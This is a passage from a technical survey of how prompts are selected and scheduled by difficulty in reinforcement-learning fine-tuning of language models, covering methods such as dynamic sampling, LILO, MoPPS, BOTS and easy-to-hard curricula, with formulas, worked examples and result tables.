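$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{init}}\,\|\,\pi^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

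where the left side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are. They describe this as a bound on expected policy improvement, but it concerns the distance to an ideal policy, and one training step may cover very little of that distance.

The inequality is also an approximation that works only for large $\beta$. The exact distance, which Bae and colleagues also derive, is $\log(1-p+pe^{1/\beta}) - p/\beta$. At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ this gives 0.120, slightly less than the supposed minimum of 0.125. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 4.3, far below the supposed 12.5, and the distance peaks near $p = 0.1$ instead of 0.5. The exact distance is still zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so those prompts remain useless, but it isn't largest for prompts that the model solves half the time.

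GRPO's division by the standard deviation further weakens the link to learnability. In a group where a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, each correct one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The mean squared advantage is then 1 for any mixed group, whereas without the division it would be $p(1-p)$. Foster and colleagues conclude that learnability drops out of their bound. Difficulty then matters mainly because it affects the chance of getting a mixed group. With groups of 8, the mean squared advantage over all groups, including uniform ones, is 34% as large for a prompt solved 5% of the time as for one solved half the time. Without the division, it is 19% as large. With groups of 64, the figures are 96% with the division and 19% without it. Learnability is therefore a better guide for variants that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, than for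 GRPO.

### Four ways to avoid wasted updates

The simplest remedy is to replace the useless groups. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamic sampling. At each step, the sampler draws a batch of prompts and the policy writes 16 rollouts for each. The program discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and puts the rest in a buffer. The sampler keeps drawing prompts until the buffer holds 512, and then the update begins. This keeps the number of useful prompts constant, whereas ordinary GRPO averages in more zeros as training goes on. When 40% of groups are mixed, filling the buffer takes 20,480 rollouts, of which the update uses 8,192.

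Balanced online difficulty filtering, from Bae and colleagues, works the same way but with a stricter criterion. It keeps a prompt only if the current policy solved it in, say, 30% to 70% of its 16 rollouts. It starts generating rollouts for new prompts while others are still running, beginning with the prompts the policy has attempted least often.

Foster and colleagues' method, LILO, ranks prompts instead of applying a threshold. It draws a pool of prompts four times the size of the training batch, samples eight responses to each, and computes $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ from the observed success rate $\hat p$. It then trains on the quarter of the pool with the highest values. If training uses only eight responses per prompt, LILO reuses the ones it sampled for the ranking.

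CoDaPO, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, introduce, combines reweighting with resampling. It gives each question the value

$$v = c \cdot 4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence, roughly the typical probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote. In each round the policy writes eight rollouts for each of 16 questions, and a first update multiplies each question's contribution by $v$. The program then takes the four questions with the highest values, repeats each of them four times, generates fresh rollouts and makes a second update. Zhou and colleagues count both updates towards the training budget.

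All four methods raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks (in %):

| Method | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 42 | 50 |
| Filter at 30–70% (Bae and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | Five benchmarks | 26.3 | 30.1 |
| Filter at 30–70% (Bae and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Five benchmarks | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| LILO with PPO (Foster and colleagues) | Rho-Math-1B | MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 |
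| LILO with GRPO (Foster and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Five benchmarks | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| CoDaPO (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Seven benchmarks | 39.1 | 41.3 |
| CoDaPO (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Seven benchmarks | 44.6 | 46.7 |

Removing zero-gradient prompts explains only part of these gains. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, it accounted for 1.0 of the 3.8 points gained by the smaller model and 0.3 of the 2.2 gained by the larger one. The rest came from also removing prompts that did have a gradient. The results of filtering on only one side are harder to explain. Removing only the never-solved prompts lowered the smaller model's average to 24.9%, and removing only the always-solved ones lowered it to 24.2%, yet removing both raised it to 27.3%. Noise may explain this, since a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark. The runs also rewarded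 format and language, so a group whose answers were all correct or all wrong could still have had a gradient.

Repeated measurement seems to have helped. When Bae and colleagues filtered the problems only once, before training, keeping those the starting model solved 20–80% of the time, the average was 26.3%, no better than with no filtering. Applying the same band throughout training gave 29.8%.

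Besides changing the sampling, CoDaPO drops the drift penalty and averages the loss over tokens. DAPO already does both, and adding CoDaPO's weighting to it raised its average from 39.5% to 41.0%. Adding the weighting to GPG, another relative of GRPO, gained only 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues also argue that repetition helps the model find a first correct answer to a hard question. But a question with no correct rollout in the first round gets a value of zero, so the second round normally leaves it out and gives the extra attempts to questions the model has just solved at least once.

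### Counting the discarded rollouts

Most of these comparisons hold the number of updates constant, which favours methods that generate several rollouts for each one they use. Yu and colleagues say dynamic sampling hardly affected their total training time, because every machine in a synchronized system waits for the longest responses anyway and the model needed fewer steps.

Le and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with GRPO, first with equal numbers of updates and then with equal numbers of rollouts. With equal updates, dynamic sampling on the 8-billion-parameter model needed about five times as many rollouts as GRPO and averaged 49.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for GRPO. With equal rollouts, it made far fewer updates and averaged only 35.1%. Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups, and most of this model's early groups were uniform, so each update required many more rollouts.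 On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points higher than GRPO with equal updates and 0.5 points lower with equal rollouts.

LILO's overhead depends on how much of each training step generation takes. With PPO, quadruple sampling raised generation time from 20 to 80 seconds per step, while the update took 200 seconds either way. Each step therefore took 27% longer, but LILO reached PPO's best MATH score in 2.5 times fewer steps, which saved about half the time. When responses are long chains of reasoning, generation takes longer than the update. In the run that Zhu and colleagues timed, it took about nine times as long as the gradient computation. Quadruple sampling would make such a step 3.7 times as long, so training would take longer overall even with the 1.5- to 3.3-fold reduction in steps that Foster and colleagues report.

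Methods that use less compute try to predict which prompts will be always or never solved before generating anything, or reuse earlier measurements. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a buffer of high-learnability prompts that the policy attempts again later with fresh rollouts. This required no additional sampling and sped up early progress, but ordinary training eventually caught up. Foster and colleagues found that refreshing a buffer only occasionally caused severe overfitting.

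### Large gradients that teach little

A group with mixed rewards may still contain nothing the model can learn. Foster and colleagues give the example of a question about the result of a coin flip. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, so the question keeps the highest possible learnability score throughout training. Random rewards have the same effect, as in GradAlign's test.

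Real improvement on the training questions may also fail to carry over to new questions. In one of Foster and colleagues' runs, accuracy on GSM8K's training problems approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO made training accuracy rise faster but didn't change the ratio between training and test accuracy. When Foster and colleagues applied LILO to Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, they still found many questions with high learnability, but training on them barely improved performance.

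*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes giving more weight to prompts with low or even zero observed success, rather than to those of medium difficulty, and reports that this helps particularly when training from scratch. This is consistent with the exact version of Bae and colleagues' formula, which gives harder prompts more weight when the drift penalty is weak.

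### Learning from uniform groups

GRPO's zero is a consequence of comparing rollouts only with each other. An all-correct group still contains correct answers, and Le and colleagues try to use them. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups alone and gives each token in a uniform group an advantage based on its entropy $H_t$, a measure of how undecided the model was at that point:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all rollouts are correct} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k - H_t) & \text{if all are wrong} \end{cases}$$

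With $\alpha = 0.1$, three tokens with entropies of 2, 0.5 and 0 get advantages of +0.2, +0.05 and 0 in a correct response, and 0, −0.15 and −0.2 in a wrong one. The method thus reinforces high-entropy tokens, the decision points in the reasoning, most when the response is correct and penalizes them least when it is wrong, so that the model can still try other branches.

With the same number of rollouts as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised the six-benchmark average from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the larger one. It also beat dynamic sampling, even when that method had several times as many rollouts. But the gain depends on $\alpha$. On three benchmarks, the smaller model scored 49.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, 46.8% with 0.05 and 45.8% with 0.3, compared with 46.8% for GRPO.

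There is also a theoretical reason for caution. If the policy always solves a prompt, there are no wrong responses to take probability from, so reinforcing every sampled response equally changes nothing on average. Weighting by the entropy $H_t$ hardly changes this, because $H_t$ depends on the preceding text and not on which token the model then chose. A uniform group can be informative when it is uniform partly by chance. If each response has a probability $p = 0.95$ of being correct, 66% of groups of eight are all correct, and reinforcing them takes probability away from the wrong answers that happened not to appear.

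For never-solved prompts, a more direct approach is to change the conditions so that some rollouts succeed. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes questions that a small model solves less than half the time and appends two unlabelled answers, a correct one from a larger model and a wrong one from the small model. The small model then writes a new group of rollouts for this easier prompt, so the update still uses only text it generated. Together with a second kind of prompt that lists the model's own wrong answers, this technique raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model's average on 16 vision-language benchmarks from 45.5% to 50.3%. Tests used the original prompts, without the added answers. The extra rollouts from both models require more compute. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) instead uses supervised training on a teacher's correct solutions for all-wrong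 groups. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) works without a teacher, adjusting the randomness of sampling for prompts that have stopped producing mixed groups.

### Reward-model scores

The rule about identical rewards has little direct use in RLHF. A reward model gives continuous scores, and two different responses almost never get exactly the same score, so a filter that removes only zero-variance groups would remove almost nothing.

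Dividing by the standard deviation creates the opposite problem when rewards are nearly equal, because it magnifies small differences. Suppose a reward model gives four responses 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, exactly as it would for scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30. If the reward model can't reliably distinguish responses that differ by 0.01, the policy gets a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction, whereas without the division the update would be small.

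Bae and colleagues extend their theory to continuous rewards. For normally distributed scores with variance $\sigma^2$, the distance between the initial policy and the policy that is ideal according to the reward model is exactly $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. This seems to favour prompts with the most varied scores, but the variance includes the reward model's errors. If a prompt's scores are the sum of true quality, with variance 0.01, and an independent error, with variance 0.25, then 96% of the total variance of 0.26 is error. Some of the variance may also come from responses that exploit the reward model's flaws, in which case selecting for variance would favour the prompts where exploitation is easiest.

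The experiments did not test this extension. Bae et al. and Foster et al. used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Le et al. list graded and ambiguous feedback as an open challenge for RL-ZVP.

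## Estimating how hard each prompt is for the current model

A sampler that favours prompts with mixed outcomes needs an estimate of the current policy's success rate on each prompt before generating rollouts. Difficulty labels computed before training can be reused without extra computation, but they go out of date once training starts to change the model.

### How quickly difficulty labels go stale

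Li, Chen and Lu (2026) measured this on GSM8K in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO for one pass over the 7,473 training problems. At 14 checkpoints, they sampled 32 responses to each of 1,495 problems, a fifth of the set with the same spread of difficulty as the whole. The average success rate on these problems rose from 65.5% to 79.8%.

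The ranking of the problems largely held, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last checkpoints. The medium band (success rates from 37.5% to 62.5%) changed much more. It started with 270 problems and ended with 160, only 56 of which had been there at the start. Most of this turnover happened early, with 59% of the original problems remaining after 100 steps and 30% after 500.

Problems can keep the same difficulty ranking while the set of medium-difficulty problems changes, because a shift shared by all problems doesn't affect their order. If the model's success rates on three problems rise from 30%, 50% and 70% to 50%, 70% and 90%, the ranking stays the same, but the medium-difficulty problem is now the first one instead of the second.

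Some of the movement is noise. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 32 responses has a standard error of about 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is 12.5 points. Li and colleagues report that 53% of problems moved at least 12.5 points in one direction and later at least 12.5 points in the other. Only 5% reversed this way when the threshold was 25 points, so many of the reversals are probably sampling error. But noise can't explain the 14-point rise in the average, and it would put a problem whose true rate stayed at 50% outside the medium band only about 11% of the time.

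Li and colleagues then compared four ways of training. Standard GRPO used every problem. A static curriculum ordered the problems from easy to hard by the starting model's success rates. The fixed-medium curriculum generated eight rollouts per problem and updated the policy only if three to five were correct. The staged curriculum began with problems solved five to seven times out of eight and moved to harder bands whenever progress on separate diagnostic problems stalled.

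| Training | Test accuracy, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 64.4% ± 0.3 |
| Fixed medium band | 64.5% ± 0.2 |
| Static easy-to-hard order | 65.2% ± 0.2 |
| Staged, in the band with 2–4 of 8 correct | 65.9% ± 0.8 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates with 1–3 of 8 correct | 64.1% ± 0.5 |

The static order did well even though its labels were out of date. At step 5,500, the labels gave the next 500 problems an average success rate of 40%, but the policy now solved them 56% of the time. The order uses the labels only to rank problems, and the ranking was still roughly right. The policy's current success rate on upcoming problems fell steadily, from 98% at step 1,000 to 15% at step 6,500, so problems still got harder for the policy, though later than planned. Outdated labels do more harm to a rule that selects prompts with success rates near 50%, because it depends on the rates themselves.

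The fixed-medium curriculum did no better than standard GRPO, even with up-to-date difficulty estimates. But Bae and colleagues, who used larger models and harder problems, found that filtering for medium difficulty throughout training helped.

The study covers one small model and one benchmark, and the staged runs drew on only 6,833 problems because the diagnostic sets took up the other 640. For the first three rows of the table, Li and colleagues report the best test score in each run, which favors those methods, whereas they chose the staged checkpoints without looking at the test set. Still, the staged curriculum beat the static order by only 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points in the three seeds, and 0.2 points is three of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Harder problems may not be the only cause of the decline in the last row, because in two of the seeds diagnostic accuracy had already fallen by 9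 and 12 points when training continued in the previous band.

*Learning Like Humans* (2025) had already named this mismatch *difficulty shift* and found that it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. To correct for this, its method re-ranks only the next batch of a fixed curriculum, just before training on it, which avoids measuring the whole pool again.

### Repeated rollouts and running averages

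The most direct estimate of a success rate is the share of correct answers among $n$ fresh rollouts. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so at $p = 0.5$ eight rollouts give an error of about 18 percentage points, and halving that error takes 32 rollouts. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the computation by generating each group in two stages. The policy first writes 4 to 8 responses to a prompt, then writes the rest of the usual 16 to 64 only if the prompt qualifies. The screening rollouts count towards the final group, so the only extra computation is on rejected prompts.

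Screening prompts with only a few rollouts tends to reject hard prompts that the model could still learn from. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, four rollouts will all be wrong 66% of the time, whereas a full group of 24 would contain at least one correct answer 92% of the time.

A running average needs no extra rollouts, because it reuses those from training. After each visit to a prompt, the new estimate is

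$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,\hat p_{\text{old}} + a x$$

where $x$ is the share of correct rollouts on this visit and $a$ is the weight of new evidence. With $a = 0.2$, averaging eventually cuts the sampling error to a third of that from a single visit. But if the success rate rises by 5 points between visits, the estimate settles 20 points behind it. A larger $a$ reduces the lag and lets in more noise. The average also gives no indication of its own reliability, so a prompt with one visit looks just as certain as a prompt with ten.

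*Learning at the Right Pace* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of smoothing to the sampling probabilities of whole clusters of related problems, which avoids estimating every prompt separately. Before training, it ranks the problems within each cluster by how improbable the reference solution is under the starting model. The sampler replaces a selected problem with the next easier one in the ranking if the policy solves it too rarely, and with the next harder one if the policy solves it too often. The method thus takes only the order of problems from old labels, the part that held up best in the GSM8K experiment, and uses live results to set the difficulty level.

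### A discounted Beta posterior

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate instead of a single number. Their method, MoPPS, uses the Beta distribution, whose two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as counts of successes and failures. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. When the policy gets $s$ of $k$ rollouts right, the update is

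$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + k - s$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the starting values and $\lambda$ is the share of old evidence that the update keeps.

Suppose a prompt starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. On the first visit, the policy gets two of eight rollouts right. The parameters become 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3 and 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7, for a mean of 0.30. On the next visit, it gets six of eight right. Now $\alpha$ is 1.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 8 and $\beta$ is 3.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6, so the mean rises to 0.57. Without discounting, the result would be Beta(9, 9) with a mean of 0.50, because rollouts from the earlier policy would count as much as the latest ones.

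To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random success rate from each candidate prompt's distribution and selects the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. This technique, called Thompson sampling, gives prompts with uncertain success rates a chance of being selected, because their draws vary widely. It takes almost no computation compared with generating text.

The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.5 with measured success rates, and the correlation rose during training before levelling off. That is only moderate accuracy, but it was enough to nearly match or beat dynamic sampling with far fewer rollouts:

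| Task and model size | Uniform | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS | Rollouts, dynamic sampling | Rollouts, MoPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 48.6% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 2,933,000 | 737,000 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 1,147,000 | 287,000 |
| Countdown (arithmetic game), 3B | 69.9% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 1,141,000 | 246,000 |
| Geometry with images, 3B | 40.7% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 1,262,000 | 492,000 |

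Uniform sampling used as many rollouts as MoPPS. On the mathematics task, the performance of uniform sampling collapsed during training, so part of MoPPS's lead there may come from avoiding that collapse.

Rough estimates of difficulty can suffice because a wide range of success rates works well. With groups of eight responses, a prompt with a success rate of 0.3 produces a group with both successes and failures 94% of the time, compared with 99% at 0.5. The sampler mostly needs to avoid prompts with success rates near 0 or 1, and an error of 20 percentage points in the middle of the range makes little difference.

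Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error, but it is weak at the group sizes they use. With eight rollouts and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 0.48, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound soon exceeds 1, the largest error possible. The experiments are better evidence. On Countdown, accuracy fell clearly when the method kept all old evidence and also fell when it kept none. The mathematics runs used no discounting, so the first two rows of the table show how plain counting performs when success rates change slowly.

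Another variant estimated every prompt's difficulty from eight rollouts of the starting model and never updated the estimates. It did well early on, but its predictions and accuracy later got worse. Starting the full method from the same rollouts required 60,000 extra rollouts, and the smaller model's final average was 51.7%, compared with 51.8% without them.

MoPPS can be slow to return to a prompt that the policy has repeatedly failed. After eight failures on a new prompt, the prompt's distribution is Beta(1, 9), and only 1% of draws from it exceed 0.4. MoPPS updates this distribution only when the policy trains on the prompt, so the chance of such a draw stays at 1% even if the policy has since learned to solve it.

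### Borrowing evidence from other prompts

*BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discounts the evidence for every prompt at every step, whether or not the policy has tried that prompt. By default, it keeps 90% of the old evidence per step. With this discounting alone, Beta(1, 9) returns to about Beta(1, 2) after 20 steps, and the sampler becomes likely to choose the prompt again.

BOTS also predicts success on prompts outside the current batch, using the success rates of a weak and a strong reference model on every prompt. If these models average 30% and 70% on the current batch and the policy averages 40%, the policy is a quarter of the way from weak to strong. For a prompt that the weak model solves 20% of the time and the strong one 80%, BOTS then predicts 20% plus a quarter of the 60-point gap, or 35%. By default, this prediction counts a tenth as much as real results, so with groups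 of 16 it adds the equivalent of 1.6 rollouts per step.

Shen and colleagues found that predictions are useful early in training and observed results are useful later. Without predictions, early sampling was almost the same as random because most prompts had no results yet. When predictions had full weight, the sampler later chose too many prompts that the policy always solved.

They also compared variants on mathematics, code and logic. The table shows how many steps each variant needed to reach random sampling's best score, relative to the number random sampling needed. Lower is better, and a dash means the variant never reached that score.

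| Sampler | Maths 1.5B | Code 1.5B | Logic 1.5B | Maths 7B | Code 7B | Logic 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static easy-to-hard order | 0.85 | – | – | 0.76 | – | 0.95 |
| Results only, no discounting | 0.89 | 1.09 | – | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Predictions only | 0.73 | 0.79 | – | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| BOTS | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.50 |

BOTS is the most dependable sampler for the smaller model, but the best sampler for the larger model varies by domain. By the end of training, BOTS's best score was at most 5% higher than random sampling's in relative terms, so its benefit was mainly that it needed fewer training steps. The results-only row represents MoPPS, but Qu and colleagues used discounting outside the mathematics task, so the row may understate how well their method performs on code and logic.

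Selecting prompts took under 0.2% of training time. That figure excludes running the reference models on the whole pool, which the dataset's creators had already done. The interpolation assumes that the policy improves on the same prompts that separate the weak model from the strong one. If both reference models always fail on a prompt, its predicted success rate stays at zero however much the policy improves.

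*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) tracks the variance of a prompt's rewards instead of its success rate, and it shares evidence among prompts that the policy represents similarly. When a new observation lies $z$ standard deviations from the prediction, the method multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $e^{-z^2}$. A deviation of 0.5 keeps 78% of that weight, and a deviation of 2 keeps only 2%. The estimate therefore adapts quickly when a prompt suddenly becomes solvable, but a single unusual group can also remove nearly all the evidence behind a well-founded estimate.

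### Predicting difficulty from the prompt itself

Prompt Curriculum Learning trains a separate value model to predict the policy's success rate and prioritises prompts with predictions near 50%. This requires one pass over each candidate prompt, plus training the value model. Measuring the success rate with eight 2,000-token responses would require generating 16,000 tokens per prompt. Because the value model generalizes across prompts, it can also score prompts the policy has never attempted, for which a Beta posterior contains no information.

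The value model can lag behind the policy because the policy keeps changing and the value model learns from recent batches. It also trains on few very easy or very hard prompts once the sampler starts to avoid them. Two problems with almost the same wording can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *Actor-Curator* (2026), a sampler that learns to choose problems directly reached a higher peak score than Prompt Curriculum Learning within 100 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model. That comparison tests the whole training method, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the value model's predictions were inaccurate.

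DOTS, the method in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025), runs the current policy on only a small set of reference prompts. As Shen and colleagues describe it, DOTS then predicts the policy's success rate on each remaining prompt from how similar its text embedding is to those of the reference prompts. In the simplest version, the prediction is the average of the reference success rates, weighted by similarity. For example, if three reference prompts have success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, and a new prompt's similarity weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is 70%.

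The number of rollouts this step needs depends on the size of the reference set, not the pool. With 200 reference prompts and eight rollouts each, an update takes 1,600 rollouts whether the pool holds ten thousand prompts or a million. DOTS discards earlier results, so it doesn't accumulate stale evidence, but it also can't use those results to correct a prediction that was wrong before. Averaging is a particular risk when the sampler targets a 50% success rate, because a prompt equally similar to one the policy always solves and one it never solves gets a prediction of exactly 50%, even if its true success rate is zero.

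The same work pairs DOTS with *rollout replay*. Unlike prompt replay, this method trains on stored rollouts from earlier steps alongside new ones. This saves generation time, but the stored rollouts come from an older policy, so they become less representative of the current one as training proceeds.

Xu and colleagues tested DOTS with rollout replay on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. It averaged 25.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 21.6% for GRPO and 28.1% for their own scheduler. Because DOTS and replay were tested together, it is unclear how much of the 3.7-point gain over GRPO comes from better difficulty estimates. Shen and colleagues intended the "predictions only" row in the BOTS table as a proxy for DOTS, but it doesn't resolve this uncertainty because it uses their interpolation between reference models instead of similarity between prompts.

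### Scores that predict improvement

All these estimators measure how well the policy performs now. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue that two prompts with the same success rate can respond very differently to further training. They call this response *learnability*, a different quantity from $p(1-p)$, and propose measuring it once, before the main run.

To see whether the difference is stable, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 epochs and classified each problem by how its reward changed. Training only on the 41% classed as learnable matched the final accuracy of training on the full pool in 3.6 times fewer steps. They then repeated the classification in two runs on smaller sets of problems. For 256 shared problems, agreement on whether a problem was learnable was high (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).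 Some of this agreement is expected because the unlearnable group includes problems that the model almost always solved from the start.

A 20-epoch run is far too expensive as preparation, so their practical method, TrajVal, trains briefly on a small random subset. It then evaluates an early and a late checkpoint of this probe run on every problem and gives each one the score

$$s = (1 - r_{\text{early}})\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{late}} - r_{\text{early}})$$

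where $r_{\text{early}}$ and $r_{\text{late}}$ are the success rates at the two checkpoints. A problem that rises from 20% to 60% scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. One that rises from 70% to 90% scores 0.06, and one that stays at 20% scores zero. An online estimator would have treated the first and last alike at the start.

The score is meant to supplement online estimates. Zhou and colleagues compress the score's range, set a minimum weight, and multiply each problem's result by the weight from an online scheduler. The static score guides sampling from the first step, when methods such as MoPPS have little evidence, and the online weight accounts for later changes in the policy. They report gains both over uniform sampling and from adding the score to existing schedulers.

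The probe run's success rates correlated well with those from the full run, at 0.94 for the early checkpoint and 0.88 for the late one. But the score depends on the difference between the early and late rates, which is noisier than either rate. If each rate has an independent error of 10 points, their difference has an error of about 14 points. Even with negative differences set to zero, a problem with no real improvement will still get a positive score about half the time.

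The score can also become outdated. Zhou and colleagues define learnability relative to a particular model, algorithm and training budget, and a short probe can't detect a problem that becomes learnable only after the model acquires another skill. Such a problem keeps the minimum static weight throughout the main run, which lowers its sampling probability even after the online scheduler detects the improvement.

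## Schedules that move from easy to hard

Knowing how hard each problem is doesn't settle how fast training should move on to harder ones. The simplest schedule divides training into stages and switches to the next difficulty level at a fixed step. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, replace these switches with gradual changes in probability. Their method, E2H Reasoner (for "easy to hard"), numbers the $K$ difficulty levels from 0 to $K-1$ and moves a bell curve along them. At step $t$ of $T$, the centre of the curve is

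$$x_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}(K-1)$$

and level $k$ has the weight

$$w_k = \exp\left(-\frac{(k-x_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + p_{\min}$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the sampling probabilities. Training reaches the hard levels sooner when the exponent $\beta$ is smaller. The spread $\sigma$ sets how much of each batch comes from neighbouring levels. Parashar and colleagues use no floor ($p_{\min} = 0$). Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, set $p_{\min}$ to 0.01 so that no level disappears from training.

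With four levels, a spread of 0.5 and that floor, the probabilities halfway through training are:

| Pace exponent | Centre | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.8% | 7.0% | 75.1% | 17.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 19.1% | 74.0% | 6.1% |

The centres differ by only 0.3 of a level, but the slower schedule draws the hardest problems about a third as often. The exponent matters even more early in training. The centre reaches the second level after 1% of training with an exponent of 0.25, 11% with 0.5 and 23% with 0.75.

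Parashar and colleagues also tried a cosine schedule with no settings to tune. With four difficulty levels, it starts with sampling probabilities of 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, from easiest to hardest. The probabilities are equal at the midpoint and reversed by the end.

### What the fixed schedules achieved

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and MATH. The table shows accuracy (%) on the hardest of the four training levels.

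| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels equally likely | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Separate stages | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian, pace 0.25, spread 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, pace 0.5, spread 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, pace 0.75, spread 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |

The Gaussian schedule has the best result in every column, but not always with the same setting. The setting that works best on Blocksworld barely improves accuracy on Countdown, and the one that more than doubles accuracy on Countdown cuts it by more than half on Blocksworld. The paper's main results use the best of the three settings for each task, so they show performance after tuning, which a setting chosen in advance may not match. The Blocksworld gain is also uncertain because the equal-shares baseline scores 21.1% in another of the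 paper's comparisons, instead of 26.3%.

On Blocksworld, including easy problems mattered more than their order. A model trained only on the hardest level scored 0% at every level, while one trained on equal shares of all four levels scored above 20% on the hardest. On Countdown, training on the hardest level alone and training on all four equally both gave 18.1%. Leaving out only the easiest level gave 21.2%, far below the best schedule's 41.0%. The well-paced Gaussian schedule also raised accuracy on Countdown problems harder than any in training, from 9.2% to 19.2%.

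Parashar and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One bounds the gap between the final policy and the best possible policy on the hardest task. The bound is the sum of the learning errors from every stage, plus a term for how far the ideal solution to each earlier stage differs from the ideal solution to the last. Neighbouring stages should therefore be similar. But every extra stage adds to the bound, and the second term is zero when training directly on the hardest task, so the theorem doesn't show that a curriculum produces a better final policy.

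The other theorem concerns the number of samples. If each stage needs $r^2$ times as many samples as the one before, then with three stages and $r = 1.4$, the first two need 26% and 51% as many as the last, and all three together need 1.77 times as many. The curriculum then uses fewer samples if direct training on the hardest task would need more than 1.77 times as many as the final stage. Parashar and colleagues illustrate this with a factor of 1.8, but they assume that factor instead of deriving it, so the example doesn't show whether easier practice saves that much.

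### Using the model's results to set the pace

Since the right pace differs between tasks, a schedule could adjust it during training. AdaRFT, from Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, keeps a target difficulty $D$ on a scale from 0 to 100. Each batch consists of the 1,024 problems closest to the target. After the update, the target moves according to the average reward $R$:

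$$D' = \text{clip}\big(D + 50\tanh(2(R - 0.5)),\; 0,\; 100\big)$$

AdaRFT raises its target difficulty by 19 points if the policy solves 70% of a batch, lowers it by 10 if the policy solves 40%, and leaves it unchanged at 50%. The difficulty scores never change, but AdaRFT relies only on the order of the problems, which stays mostly accurate as the scores become outdated.

Shi and colleagues compared AdaRFT with ordinary PPO and with a fixed schedule whose target difficulty rises linearly. They trained two models on three pools of 10,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy (%) over six benchmarks after 100 steps.

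| Model and pool | PPO | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mostly hard | 37.4 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| 1.5B, even | 37.2 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
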